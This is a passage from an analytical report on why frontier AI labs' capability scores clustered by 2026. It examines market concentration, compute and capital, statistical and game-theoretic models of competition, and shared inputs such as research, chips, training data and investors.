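A survey by another investor, a16z, puts OpenAI first instead. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* gives OpenAI about 56% of large companies' spending on models. a16z has invested in OpenAI and surveyed only 100 executives. The two surveys cover different periods and kinds of spending, so both may be right. In each survey, one lab receives more than half the spending, and The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* describes the market as "consolidating into an oligopoly".

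Du found instead that concentration fell steadily, from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, and called the later market moderately concentrated. That label uses an old threshold of 2,500, and under the current one the market would still be highly concentrated. The datasets Du describes cover prices and technical details, and it isn't clear where the market shares come from.

The revenue figure in the table's last row comes from an analysis by The Information, reported in The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits 80 billion*. It overstates concentration in the whole market because it covers only startups, which leaves out Google and Meta. Still, other evidence points to a large revenue gap. China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, even though Chinese models accounted for about 66% of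 OpenRouter usage in July.

OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to shop around for cheap models, but ordinary businesses are moving in the same direction. Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* cites a September 2026 survey of 200 companies in which open-weight models handled more than a third of the tokens used, up from 23% a year earlier. It also reports that Microsoft and Meta, two large customers of Anthropic, had cut their internal use of Claude in favour of their own tools. Usage is therefore spreading across more labs, though two of them still receive most of the money.

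### Capital and computing power

The differences in capital are even larger. Anthropic raised $107 billion in its November 2026 stock market listing, including a private placement, according to Pejic. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, had raised $75 billion in its listing in June. The latest rounds in Midgard's table for Mistral, Moonshot AI and Thinking Machines were about €1.7 billion each, so Anthropic's listing raised more than 50 times as much as any of those rounds.

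Computing power is more evenly divided, at least among the five largest American labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each used at the end of 2025, measured in equivalent Nvidia H100 chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so OpenAI might not have had the most. But OpenAI probably had only about three times as much as SpaceXAI.

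All the leading labs have expanded quickly. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This growth could reflect intensifying competition, but labs would also expand if their customers simply wanted to use more AI. About half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025 went to serving users, which left at most about half for improving its models.

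The labs don't own most of the world's AI chips or even use most of them. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, an Epoch AI article, estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025 and that the top five labs together probably used less than half. Ownership is more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

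New labs can enter more easily because they can rent chips instead of building data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent most of their chips. Renting also makes labs depend on companies they compete with. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google. If those companies stopped renting to rivals, the number of labs able to train a frontier model could drop quickly.

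### A two-company race?

By late 2026, several writers described the top of the market as a race between two companies, but they disagreed about which two. In July, SemiAnalysis called OpenAI and Anthropic a duopoly. It ranked Google fifth, which it blamed on Google's decision to lease up to a million of its own AI chips to Anthropic with no way to take them back, and thought Meta might overtake Google within six months. Parekh named the same two leaders in November, but Pejic chose Anthropic and Google in December.

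Pejic focuses on the labs' access to money. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, compared with Anthropic's $17 billion, and its operating losses were 24 times higher than Anthropic's. The revenue gap is partly due to accounting, since Anthropic counts all sales through cloud partners and OpenAI leaves out the partners' share. Pejic expects that if OpenAI went public, investors would value it below its last private valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would make it harder for OpenAI to pay for computing power. Google can fund its models from its other businesses.

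Pejic also assumes that more money often leads directly to better models. The record since 2025 doesn't fit this well. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 and still caught up with OpenAI's ECI score in 2026. Google's position has also changed too quickly to predict confidently. Four months after SemiAnalysis ranked Google fifth, PYMNTS reported that the company's Gemini 4 Carbon had led the Artificial Analysis index until Claude Fable 5.2 passed it.

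OpenAI and Anthropic are the two leaders, but neither company's position is secure. Mint's *Anthropic’s giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* reports that OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's, but that Anthropic was ahead by the third quarter of 2026. A market with very few large sellers can still be highly competitive if each can quickly take business from the other. Competition among the leading labs is much stronger than in 2023, when OpenAI had half of the business market and no close rival, but mainly because two or three labs are competing harder. Since mid-2025, revenue and capital have become more concentrated among them, so a growing number of well-funded competitors can't explain why the leaders score so close together.

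Artificial Analysis' claim that there was "no consolidation" in 2025 fits the labs behind the leaders better than the leaders themselves. More labs sell usable models than in 2023, prices for any given capability have fallen steeply, and businesses are giving more of their work to cheaper models. Some labs have entered for reasons that have little to do with the market. South Korea, for example, runs a national contest that gives winning labs public funding and guaranteed access to chips. Most of the labs behind the leaders earn far less from AI than Anthropic or OpenAI, so they can stay close only if someone else covers their costs or if catching up is much cheaper than leading.

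## The case that competition causes the clustering

More labs near the frontier would probably mean smaller gaps between the best of them, even if nobody worked any harder. The case for competition also includes the claim that rivalry between the labs keeps pulling their scores together, which is harder to show.

### More labs, smaller gaps

Suppose each lab's capability is an independent random draw from the same normal distribution (the bell curve). With five labs, the best is on average 0.67 standard deviations ahead of the second and 2.33 ahead of the fifth. With 13 labs, those gaps shrink to 0.50 and 1.28, even though no lab has changed its effort, methods or budget. The gaps shrink because more draws land in the upper part of the curve, which falls off too steeply for one lab to get far ahead of the others.

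As the top five labs move closer together, the field as a whole spreads out. The average distance between the best lab and the worst grows from 2.33 to 3.34 standard deviations, because some of the extra labs score at the lower end. The best lab also improves, from 1.16 standard deviations above the average to 1.67.

The gap between first and second varies a lot around its average. A post on R-bloggers, *maximal spacing around order statistics*, gives a rule of thumb that the top gap in large normal samples follows an exponential distribution. Applied roughly to 13 labs, the rule implies that about a quarter of the time the leader would be ahead by more than 0.67 standard deviations, the average lead with five labs. A single snapshot of the top two labs is therefore weak evidence about how many labs are competing.

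The result also depends on the shape of the distribution, especially its upper tail. Very good draws are more common in an exponential distribution than in a normal one. With exponential draws, the average gap between first and second stays the same as labs are added, because however high the second-best draw is, the best one beats it on average by the distribution's mean. The next three gaps average a half, a third and a quarter of that, so the average gap between first and fifth stays the same too. These values follow from a formula in Viharos's *Generalized Rényi statistics*.

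The table adds a uniform distribution, in which every score up to a fixed maximum is equally likely. All gaps are in standard deviations.

| Distribution | First to second, 5 labs | First to second, 13 labs | First to fifth, 5 labs | First to fifth, 13 labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.58 | 0.25 | 2.31 | 0.99 |
| Normal | 0.67 | 0.50 | 2.33 | 1.28 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

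A dozen labs are too few to tell which of these distributions is closest to the truth. The uniform distribution would fit a field where every lab is held back by the same limit. The exponential one would fit a field where a lab occasionally makes a big jump, as OpenAI did with o1.

Even with a normal distribution, the entry of new labs alone explains the ECI scores poorly. Between August 2023 and August 2024, the gap between the first and fifth labs fell by 78%, from 12.6 points to 2.8. Going from five labs to 13 would have cut the gap by 45%, and the actual increase that year was smaller, since Anthropic, Google and Meta were already training models in 2023. From the end of 2024 to 2026, the number of labs that had come near the frontier rose from eight to 12. With nothing else changed, this should have shortened the fifth lab's lag by about 16%, but the lag grew by about five weeks.

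### Why real labs are not independent draws

Real labs have a lot in common, including published research and the chips they use. In the illustration, each lab's capability would then have a part that all labs share and a part of its own. The shared part moves every score by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gaps between them. If the correlation between any two labs is 0.75, every gap is half as large as it would be with independent labs. Five such labs would have an average top gap of 0.33 standard deviations, compared with 0.50 for 13 independent ones. An increase in what labs have in common can therefore narrow the gaps as the entry of new labs does, and by more.

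Labs also have very different budgets. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that advances at the frontier come mainly from more training compute, with only modest contributions from shared algorithmic progress or a developer's own technology. So a lab with little compute draws its scores from a lower distribution than OpenAI does. If its average is two standard deviations lower, it would beat any one of the bigger labs only about 8% of the time, and the best of them even less often. Adding eight labs like that would put more names on the chart but wouldn't change the gap at the top much.

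Finally, labs don't start from scratch with each model. A lab that is ahead can build on the work that put it there, which helps explain how OpenAI held first place for most of the period to June 2026. A follower can also look at what the leader has released before deciding what to work on. The follower's result then depends on the leader's, which makes this an effect of rivalry and not just of entry.

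### Racing harder does not by itself close a gap

Theory gives some reason to expect each lab to try harder when there are more labs. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models labs that choose how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. Moving faster gives a lab a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but adds to the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every lab's stake. In the model, adding labs makes each one race harder if the industry's total risk at a given level of research doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every new lab brings its own risk, the share of computing power each lab devotes to research can fall as labs are added.

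In Gan's main scenario, three labs go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months if they race and 69 months if they all follow a common rule. These numbers are illustrative and aren't estimated from real labs. The labs are alike and choose the same research share, so they arrive together whether or not they race.

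If the other labs stay a fixed time behind the leader, faster progress from competition would widen the gaps between their scores. Competition can explain the clustering only if it speeds up the followers more than the leader.

### A game of leaderboards

Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, offer the most direct attempt to explain why followers might gain more. They treat the labs as players in a game. Each lab decides how much to invest in each of several capabilities, such as coding, maths and science. A production function turns the investment into capability, and it can differ between labs, so the same money might buy one lab more coding ability than another. The lab's payoff is its average chance of beating a rival, minus its costs:

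payoff = average over rivals of [ Σ w_k × σ(θ_k − θ′_k) ] − cost of investment

θ_k is the lab's capability in category k, θ′_k is the rival's and w_k is the weight of the category. The function σ turns a difference in capability into a probability of winning, just as the Arena's formula does. Raman and colleagues don't assume that labs literally aim for a high place on the Arena. They use the win rate as a simple stand-in for doing well relative to competitors.

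This payoff gives labs the strongest incentive to improve when the race is close, so laggards don't have a stronger motive than anyone else. On the Arena's scale, gaining 10 rating points raises a lab's predicted win rate by 1.4 percentage points if it is level with its rival, but by only 0.5 if it is 400 rating points behind.

In the model, diminishing returns help a lab that is behind. The more a lab has already invested in a capability, the less it gains from investing a bit more. A lab that trails in maths can still make easy improvements that the leader has probably already made.

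Adding competitors doesn't strengthen a lab's incentive to improve in this model. The payoff is an average over rivals, so if all the labs are level, a lab gains the same from improving whether it faces one rival or twelve. The model describes rivalry within a fixed group of labs and doesn't support the idea that new entrants make everyone work harder.

Whether the gaps close depends on a condition Raman and colleagues call catch-up. With one follower and one capability, the follower must improve in each period by at least a fixed fraction, β, of its gap. If β is 0.5 and the lab is 20 points behind, it has to gain at least 10 points. The general version adds up all labs and categories, so one lab can fall short if others make up for it.

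Raman and colleagues prove that every gap eventually disappears if the labs meet this condition and returns keep diminishing towards zero. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so any lab will spend only a limited amount in one period. With limited spending and diminishing returns, the labs' improvements shrink towards zero. Under the catch-up condition, the gaps can't be larger than the improvements divided by β, so the gaps shrink towards zero too.

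But this kind of convergence happens in a field where progress is running out, and AI progress sped up between 2023 and 2026. The trend in the ECI frontier rose from 6 points a year to 14, and the largest labs enormously increased their spending on computing power instead of staying within a limit. When the leader keeps improving, a follower that closes a constant share of the gap each period never fully catches up. If the leader gains 10 points per period and the follower gains 48% of the gap, the gap settles at about 21 points, because at that distance the follower also gains 10. If the leader starts gaining 20 points per period, the gap settles at about 42.

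Raman and colleagues also show how the game can produce catch-up. The guaranteed rate of catch-up is higher if trailing labs have more room for cheap improvement, if winning more comparisons is worth more to them, and if their costs rise more slowly as they invest more. Competition matters here because labs in the game invest only to beat rivals. A real lab could also earn more from a better model without rivals, and it would still work hardest where improvement was cheapest. Diminishing returns would help followers catch up whatever their motive.

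### What happened on the Arena

Raman and colleagues compare their model with Arena ratings of 422 AI models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They use the eight categories available throughout that period, including coding, maths, creative writing and instruction following.

The ratings moved closer together between July 2024 and September 2026. The gap between the leader and the 10th-ranked model fell by 53%, averaged over the categories, and the gaps to the 20th and 50th models fell by 61% and 66%. The number of labs within 100 points of the leader also grew 2.4-fold, so the top labs releasing more models each wasn't the only cause. Because the number of labs within 200 points grew only 1.4-fold, many labs probably moved up from further back.

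The gaps between ranks may have shrunk partly because the list has more models. If scores are normally distributed, the 50th of 100 models is about 2.5 standard deviations below the best, while the 50th of 400 is only about 1.8 below. A leaderboard that keeps adding models would show shrinking gaps even if nobody were catching up. Counting labs within a fixed distance avoids part of this problem, but that count also rises when new labs arrive. Clustering is also much stronger on the Arena than on the ECI.

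To test for catch-up, Raman and colleagues looked at what happened when a lab replaced its highest-rated model. Twelve labs had done this at least four times with enough votes on the new model, giving 106 replacements. For each category, the regression was:

improvement = lab's usual improvement in that category + typical improvement in that category that quarter + β × gap to the best rival + error

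The estimated slope, β, was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. If a lab was 10 points further behind in a category, its next model improved by 4.8 points more. The slope was positive for 10 of the 12 labs and steepest among the weaker models. Measuring the gap to the second-best rival, or to the average of the top three, gave almost the same result. The slope rose from 0.46 in 2025 to 0.85 in 2026.

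A positive slope could be regression to the mean. If an unlucky set of votes makes a model's rating 10 points too low, the model will look 10 points further behind than it is, and its successor's improvement will look 10 points larger than it is. Such errors could make models appear to be catching up even if they weren't.

Raman and colleagues tested in two ways whether noise could explain the result. First, they used the Arena's own margins of error to subtract the expected effect of noise, which reduced the slope only from 0.487 to 0.480. Second, they randomly split 116,257 individual votes in half and calculated ratings for the same models from each half. No model had changed between the halves, so any apparent catch-up from one to the other had to be noise. The slope of that catch-up averaged 0.10, well below 0.48. The votes covered only four months of 2025 and three of the eight categories,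 but noise would have to be several times larger elsewhere to explain the whole result.

Customers spread their usage more widely across labs over the same period. Raman and colleagues matched the Arena ratings to usage data from OpenRouter and found that models within 150 points of the leader handled 70% of the tokens. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of labs (how many equally large labs would give the same concentration) grew 2.7-fold. This is consistent with more competition, but also with models becoming similar for some other reason and customers shopping around in response.

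### Close overall, different in detail

The labs kept distinct strengths even as their overall ratings converged. Raman and colleagues removed each lab's overall level and each category's difficulty from the ratings and looked at what was left. In 29 of 104 combinations of lab and category, the lab stayed on the same side of its expected level in every quarter. Almost no combinations would show this pattern if the direction changed at random each quarter. Anthropic, for example, was consistently weaker than expected in the English category, and Cohere was consistently stronger in creative writing.

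Google and Meta both did relatively well in creative writing and long conversations and worse in coding and maths, while OpenAI and Anthropic both did relatively well at following instructions and handling longer queries. Across all labs, though, the profiles of strengths and weaknesses were barely more alike than if the researchers had shuffled the scores at random. The differences grew at first and then shrank, so the labs may be getting more alike in this respect too.

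The game can produce this combination of close totals and different strengths. In one of Raman and colleagues' examples, there are two labs and two equally important capabilities, and each lab is four times as productive as the other in one of them. Each lab invests only in the capability it is better at, and they tie overall with a 50% win rate each. Labs with identical production functions, by contrast, can end up building identical models. Competition can therefore produce a tie whether it leads labs to specialize or to build similar models.

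### Are the labs reacting to each other?

Raman and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish that evaluation causes the convergence. They say finding the cause is especially hard because competition and model development evolve together.

An additional test by Raman and colleagues weakens the rivalry explanation more than their main result suggests. A lab can have a large gap because its own model is weak or because its best rival is strong. If labs respond to rivals, a stronger rival should predict a stronger next model. The researchers separated these two causes of the gap and found no sign of that pattern. The coefficient on the rival's strength was −0.08, with a standard error of 0.12. If labs closed 48% of any gap regardless of its cause, the coefficient would be 0.48, far outside the margin of error.

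The lab's own weakness explains the pattern instead. When a model was unusually good or bad for its lab, only about 36% of the difference carried over to its successor. So part of the apparent catch-up may be labs returning to their usual level after a disappointing model. The checks for noisy votes can't rule this out, because the disappointing model really was worse.

However, this test can't detect a reaction that all the labs share, because it removes whatever happened to all of them in the same quarter to avoid confusing general progress with a reaction to rivals. If OpenAI's release of o1 made every other lab work harder on everything, the test would remove that effect along with the general progress. It can detect a narrower reaction, such as a lab putting extra effort into coding because a rival has become unusually good at it. The lack of evidence for such narrow reactions leaves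 open whether the labs drive each other to spend more in general.

### When the close race comes first

If labs work harder when their scores are close, the closeness may be causing the effort, because a lab that is level with its rival has a lot to gain from pulling ahead. This is at least as plausible as the effort causing the closeness, so even clear evidence of the pattern wouldn't show that extra effort brought the scores together.

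This idea is central to *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005). The paper models many industries, each with two firms that are either level or one step apart. Each firm can pay for research that gives it a chance of moving up a step. A firm that is behind can also copy the leader for free, which moves it up at a rate h. Competition is stronger when level firms are less able to collude on prices.

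When competition gets stronger, firms that are level with their rivals earn less from staying level, so they do more research to get ahead. Aghion and colleagues call this the escape-competition effect. Firms that are behind do less research, because catching up would only bring them into a fierce price war. This is called the Schumpeterian effect, after the economist Joseph Schumpeter. Together, the two effects produce an inverted U, with innovation first rising and then falling as competition increases.

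The model also predicts that competition makes close races rarer, because level firms try harder to pull ahead and firms that have fallen behind try less hard to catch up. The table shows the share of time that one firm is ahead, calculated from Aghion and colleagues' formulas for a hypothetical industry where each step doubles productivity.

| | Full collusion between level firms | No collusion |
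|---|---|---|
| Copying is slow (h = 0.1) | 69% | 80% |
| Copying is fast (h = 1) | 27% | 44% |

Competition widens the average gap in both rows. Copying keeps the firms close, because it reduces their time apart by far more than competition increases it.

Aghion and colleagues tested their predictions with data on 311 British firms in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin profit margins were. The data showed the inverted U, and *An empirical model of fleet modernization*, a 2024 study of Brazilian airlines, cites later work that found a similar pattern in Dutch industry. More competitive industries also had larger gaps in productivity between the leading firm and the rest, but the difference was small. Across years within the same industry, a typical increase in competition went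 with a rise of about 0.02 in the gap, which averaged 0.49.

Innovation can also change how competitive an industry is, so they used changes in competition that had little to do with innovation, such as the privatisations under Margaret Thatcher and the European single market. They still found the inverted U. The research on AI labs has no equivalent yet. Raman and colleagues observe effort and closeness changing together, but they have no outside event that changed only one of them.

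Gan's model gives an even stronger reason not to infer rivalry from a chart of close scores. If every lab published its discoveries immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. The labs would be perfectly clustered, but they would have no motive to race and would slow to the pace of the common rule.

### How a defender could reply

The order of events in 2023 and 2024 favours competition as a cause. xAI entered in 2023, when OpenAI had a large lead and no close rival, so close scores can't have attracted it. Anthropic and Google were also working on their models well before scores converged in 2024, and at least some of that work was a response to OpenAI's success. After 2024, when several labs were already close, it is much harder to say whether the competition or the close scores came first.

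A defender could also object that Aghion and colleagues study a different kind of competition. Their model always has two firms, and more competition means less collusion between them. The claim about AI is largely about new labs entering, which can fill the gaps between existing labs even if it discourages some laggards. In the model, laggards also earn nothing until they catch up, and leaders stop doing research once they are ahead, neither of which is true of AI labs. Governments, investors or parent companies fund many of the trailing labs, so the prospect of thin profits may not deter those labs.

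Some evidence suggests that falling behind makes people try harder. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), participants raced in pairs. Each round, a player could choose a safe option and advance one step, or an unsafe one and advance one and a half, with a higher immediate payoff but a growing risk of a setback. The odds of a player choosing the unsafe option were about 80% higher after their opponent had done so. If both had just played safe, being one step further behind raised the odds by about a third.

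The Arena data lack this kind of direct reaction to a rival, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiment supported neither of its preregistered hypotheses, and the result about position came from exploratory analysis. That result was only just statistically significant, and it stopped being significant when Fernández Domingos and Han left out the players' first moves. The players could also speed up at will by accepting more risk, whereas a lab usually needs more chips, more researchers or better ideas.

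A race for computing power favours whoever has the most money. If Anthropic and OpenAI respond to each other by buying more chips, they may stay level while both pull away from labs that can't afford to follow. The ECI standings of August 2026 fit this pattern, with Anthropic and OpenAI well ahead of the other labs. So the same rivalry could be keeping the top two close together and widening their lead over the rest.

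For labs with less money, the most convincing reply is that competition gives them a reason to copy. The copying rate in Aghion and colleagues' model is fixed, but a real lab has to put people and computing power into working out what a rival did. Other labs would probably have followed o1 more slowly if they hadn't had a rival to catch. But their urgency would have achieved little if o1's methods had been hard to rediscover.

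## The case that shared knowledge, chips and money cause it

Labs could produce models with similar scores without trying to beat one another, because they read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers, train on chips from the same factories and raise money from similar investors. On this view, a lab that stopped caring about its rivals but kept its staff, chips and budget would still produce models that score close to theirs.

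### Ideas and the people who carry them

Labs share knowledge most openly through published research. Nearly every leading model is a version of the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Smaller labs publish too. DeepSeek, for example, described a form of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that needs less computing power. Epoch AI points out that the labs with the most computing power can copy such methods as easily as anyone else. Copying in both directions makes the labs' methods more alike, but it doesn't narrow the gap in how many chips they have.

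Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge that published papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and xAI's early team included people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of this movement would happen without a race, since several of the leading American labs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and California law doesn't let employers enforce non-compete agreements.

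The evidence on staff moves is mostly anecdotal, though, and the moves don't clearly favour the labs that are behind. Epoch AI notes that some researchers leave OpenAI for poorer labs such as Mistral, while others move the other way for better pay. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Staff know-how also isn't enough by itself, or the new labs led by former OpenAI executives would be nearer the frontier.

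### What followed o1

Proof that something can be done, like Bannister's four-minute mile, can matter a lot when research is expensive. Suppose a project costs $100 million, would be worth $500 million if it worked, and has a 10% chance of working. Its expected payoff is $50 million, less than its cost, so a sensible lab wouldn't fund it. If another lab shows that the idea works, raising the chance of success to 70%, the expected payoff rises to $350 million and the project is clearly worth funding, even though the other lab has explained nothing.

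The first reasoning models are the best-known case. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024. It did not disclose the details of the training method, but it showed that reinforcement learning could teach a model to reason at length, and that the answers improved when the model spent longer on them. The table uses dates and scores from Epoch AI and the gaps already given for R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

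| Model | Lab | Release | Months after o1-mini | ECI compared with the full o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 0 | 6 points below |
| o1 | OpenAI | 17 December 2024 | 3.2 | – |
| R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | 3 points below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 5.4 | less than 1 point below |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | late March 2025 | about 6.5 | 2 points above |
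| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 7.1 | 4 points above |

Three other labs had strong reasoning models within seven months of the first announcement. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, reasoning models were as big an improvement as the Transformer, at least on some benchmarks.

Epoch AI's newsletter also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the basic result within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. If that's true, the idea spread almost at once, and Anthropic spent most of the next five months turning it into a product. Even a lab that knew exactly what to do would need about three months for a new training run, by Epoch AI's estimate. DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after o1-mini, so it must have started very soon after the announcement or already been working on the idea.

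That second possibility weakens the comparison with Bannister. If several labs were already trying to train models to reason, they would have succeeded at about the same time anyway, and OpenAI was first. But shared knowledge would still explain the clustering, because the labs would have been drawing on the same earlier research instead of on OpenAI's proof that it could be done.

A case from biology comes closer to showing that scores can converge without a commercial race. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, won a scientific contest in late 2020. Within seven months, a small academic team that knew its broad design but not the details had built RoseTTAFold, which scored about 80% on the contest's accuracy measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Epoch AI roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute (the total calculation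 used to train a model) as AlphaFold 2. Academics also compete for prestige, and this team didn't fully catch up, but it got most of the way without a product to sell.

Something similar has happened with language models, though only small ones. Olmo 3, from the non-profit institute Ai2, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as much text, partly thanks to distillation. Ai2 isn't among the twelve labs on the frontier charts because it doesn't train models nearly as large as theirs. A group without a commercial stake can therefore keep up in technique but still not reach the top of the chart because it lacks chips.

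### The same chips, data and investors

Almost all the labs get their chips from one supply chain, which Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes. Nvidia's chips made up over 66% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of these chips. Three companies supply most of the fast memory inside them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines that TSMC relies on. The main exception is Huawei, with about 6% of the chips in 2025.

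Common suppliers limit how far one lab can get ahead. When Nvidia releases a better chip, every lab that can pay gets it in roughly the same period. Labs also need a long time to turn money into computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the largest data centres take about two years to build. Most of the big AI companies also say they want more chips than they can get. A lab that suddenly received $50 billion therefore couldn't be ten times ahead by the following spring. But scarcity can also widen the gaps between labs, because chips tend to go to whoever pays most or ordered first.

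The labs share suppliers of training material too. Much of this material now consists of reinforcement-learning environments, which are automatically marked practice tasks, such as learning to use a copy of a website. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at labs and environment companies for Epoch AI, call these environments central to how the frontier labs train their models. According to SemiAnalysis, the data contractor Scale AI took in more than $1.4 billion in 2024 from customers that included all the labs. Two labs that pay the same contractor for similar tasks will probably have models that are good at similar things.

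Labs try to limit this kind of sharing when they can. After Meta's deal with the contractor Scale AI, several labs mostly stopped using Scale because they didn't want Meta to see what data they were requesting. Invisible Technologies says an exclusive training environment costs four to five times as much as one that competitors can also license, though it sells these environments and so has an interest in the matter. If the figure is right, some labs think it's worth paying much more for training material their rivals don't have.

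Capital is the most unevenly distributed of these inputs, and Anthropic's share sale was far larger than the smaller labs' funding. The top labs, however, have similar access to capital, and both Anthropic and OpenAI are getting the money to expand quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic, which started with less, and threefold at OpenAI.

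### Is there a secret sauce?

If labs share nearly everything, they should get about the same performance from the same amount of compute. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, three researchers at MIT tested this on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and estimated each model's training compute from its size and the amount of text it was trained on. Their regression splits performance into four parts:

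ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

Here y is the model's score, corrected for guessing. The left side is the log-odds of y, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The period term is what all developers gained over time at a given level of compute, which the researchers treat as shared progress. The developer term is the secret sauce, meaning whatever lets one company consistently get more from its compute than another. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

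Across all 809 models, developers' proprietary methods account for 14% of the variation in scores, and compute accounts for 32%. Proprietary methods account for up to 34% in some narrower samples, and compute accounts for 45% among the ten major developers. Shared progress accounts for only 3% to 10% of the variation, but it adds up over time. Matching a late-2024 model with early-2023 methods would have taken 7.5 times as much compute.

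Compute accounts for most of the performance of the best models. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, trained with an estimated 5,000 times as much compute. Between the two, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. More compute added 2.9, shared progress added 0.7 and the developer's own technique added 0.3. The model-specific term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was relatively inefficient for an OpenAI model. Compute's share of the best model's performance rose from 77% to 88%.

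The gaps between labs' scores depend on how much compute each lab has relative to the others, and on whether their techniques are about equally good. A 5,000-fold increase in compute that every lab made at the same pace would explain all of the progress without explaining the size of those gaps.

On technique, the estimates favour the shared-inputs explanation. The regression's developer terms, converted into compute, imply that xAI was about 13 times as efficient as a typical small developer, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9, Google 6, Meta 5 and DeepSeek 2.3. The first four are within roughly a factor of two of one another, whereas two models from the same company can differ 41-fold in efficiency. But the margins of error for xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic are so wide that the data are compatible with these three having no advantage over a small developer.

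The paper has other weaknesses as evidence about the labs of 2026. It leaves out reasoning models, and when the researchers added ten of them, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale. The leading labs don't publish the size of their models, so the compute figures for the most important data points are outsiders' guesses. When the researchers dropped those guesses, DeepSeek V3 became the best model in the last period. More compute then added 1.5 to the log-odds and shared progress added 0.7, so compute was still the largest factor but much less dominant.

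The period term doesn't prove that anyone shared knowledge, either, because it would look the same if each lab had found the improvements by itself. The researchers also conclude from the differences between developers that techniques may spread more slowly than people often assume, which counts against the idea that knowledge simply flows to everyone.

### What a doubling of compute is worth

Even large differences in compute produce modest differences in scores, because scores tend to rise with the logarithm of compute. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, however much compute a lab already has. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI found that scores rose by around 12 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute, once models were large enough to do better than guessing. A lab with half as much compute as the leader would therefore score less than four percentage points lower.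 The gap would be about the same whether the two labs spent $10 million and $5 million or $1 billion and $500 million.

The same calculation is possible for the ECI, with a few assumptions. Suppose the compute behind frontier models grows fivefold a year, and better algorithms let labs get the same result with a third of the compute each year. Together these make "effective compute" grow 15-fold a year, which is 3.9 doublings. The ECI frontier has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, according to Epoch AI. Dividing 15 points and 12 months by 3.9 gives:

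one doubling of effective compute ≈ 3.8 ECI points ≈ 3.1 months of progress

So a lab with half the leader's effective compute should be about four points and three months behind, and one with a tenth should be about 13 points and ten months behind.

The fivefold growth in compute is Epoch AI's trend since 2020, and it may not describe 2026 well. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 and put more of its effort into training a smaller model after the initial stage. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, which is not included in training compute.

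The threefold gain from algorithms is even less certain. It is close to MIT's result of about 3.5-fold a year, which comes from a 7.5-fold gain between the midpoints of the first and last periods. Ho and colleagues' central estimate, from the data behind the ECI, is sixfold, but their range runs from no gain to 50-fold. The table shows how much depends on these numbers.

| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | One doubling in ECI points | One doubling in months |
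|---|---|---|---|
| 5× | none | 6.5 | 5.2 |
| 3× | 3× | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| 5× | 3× | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 5× | 6× | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 5× | 50× | 1.9 | 1.5 |

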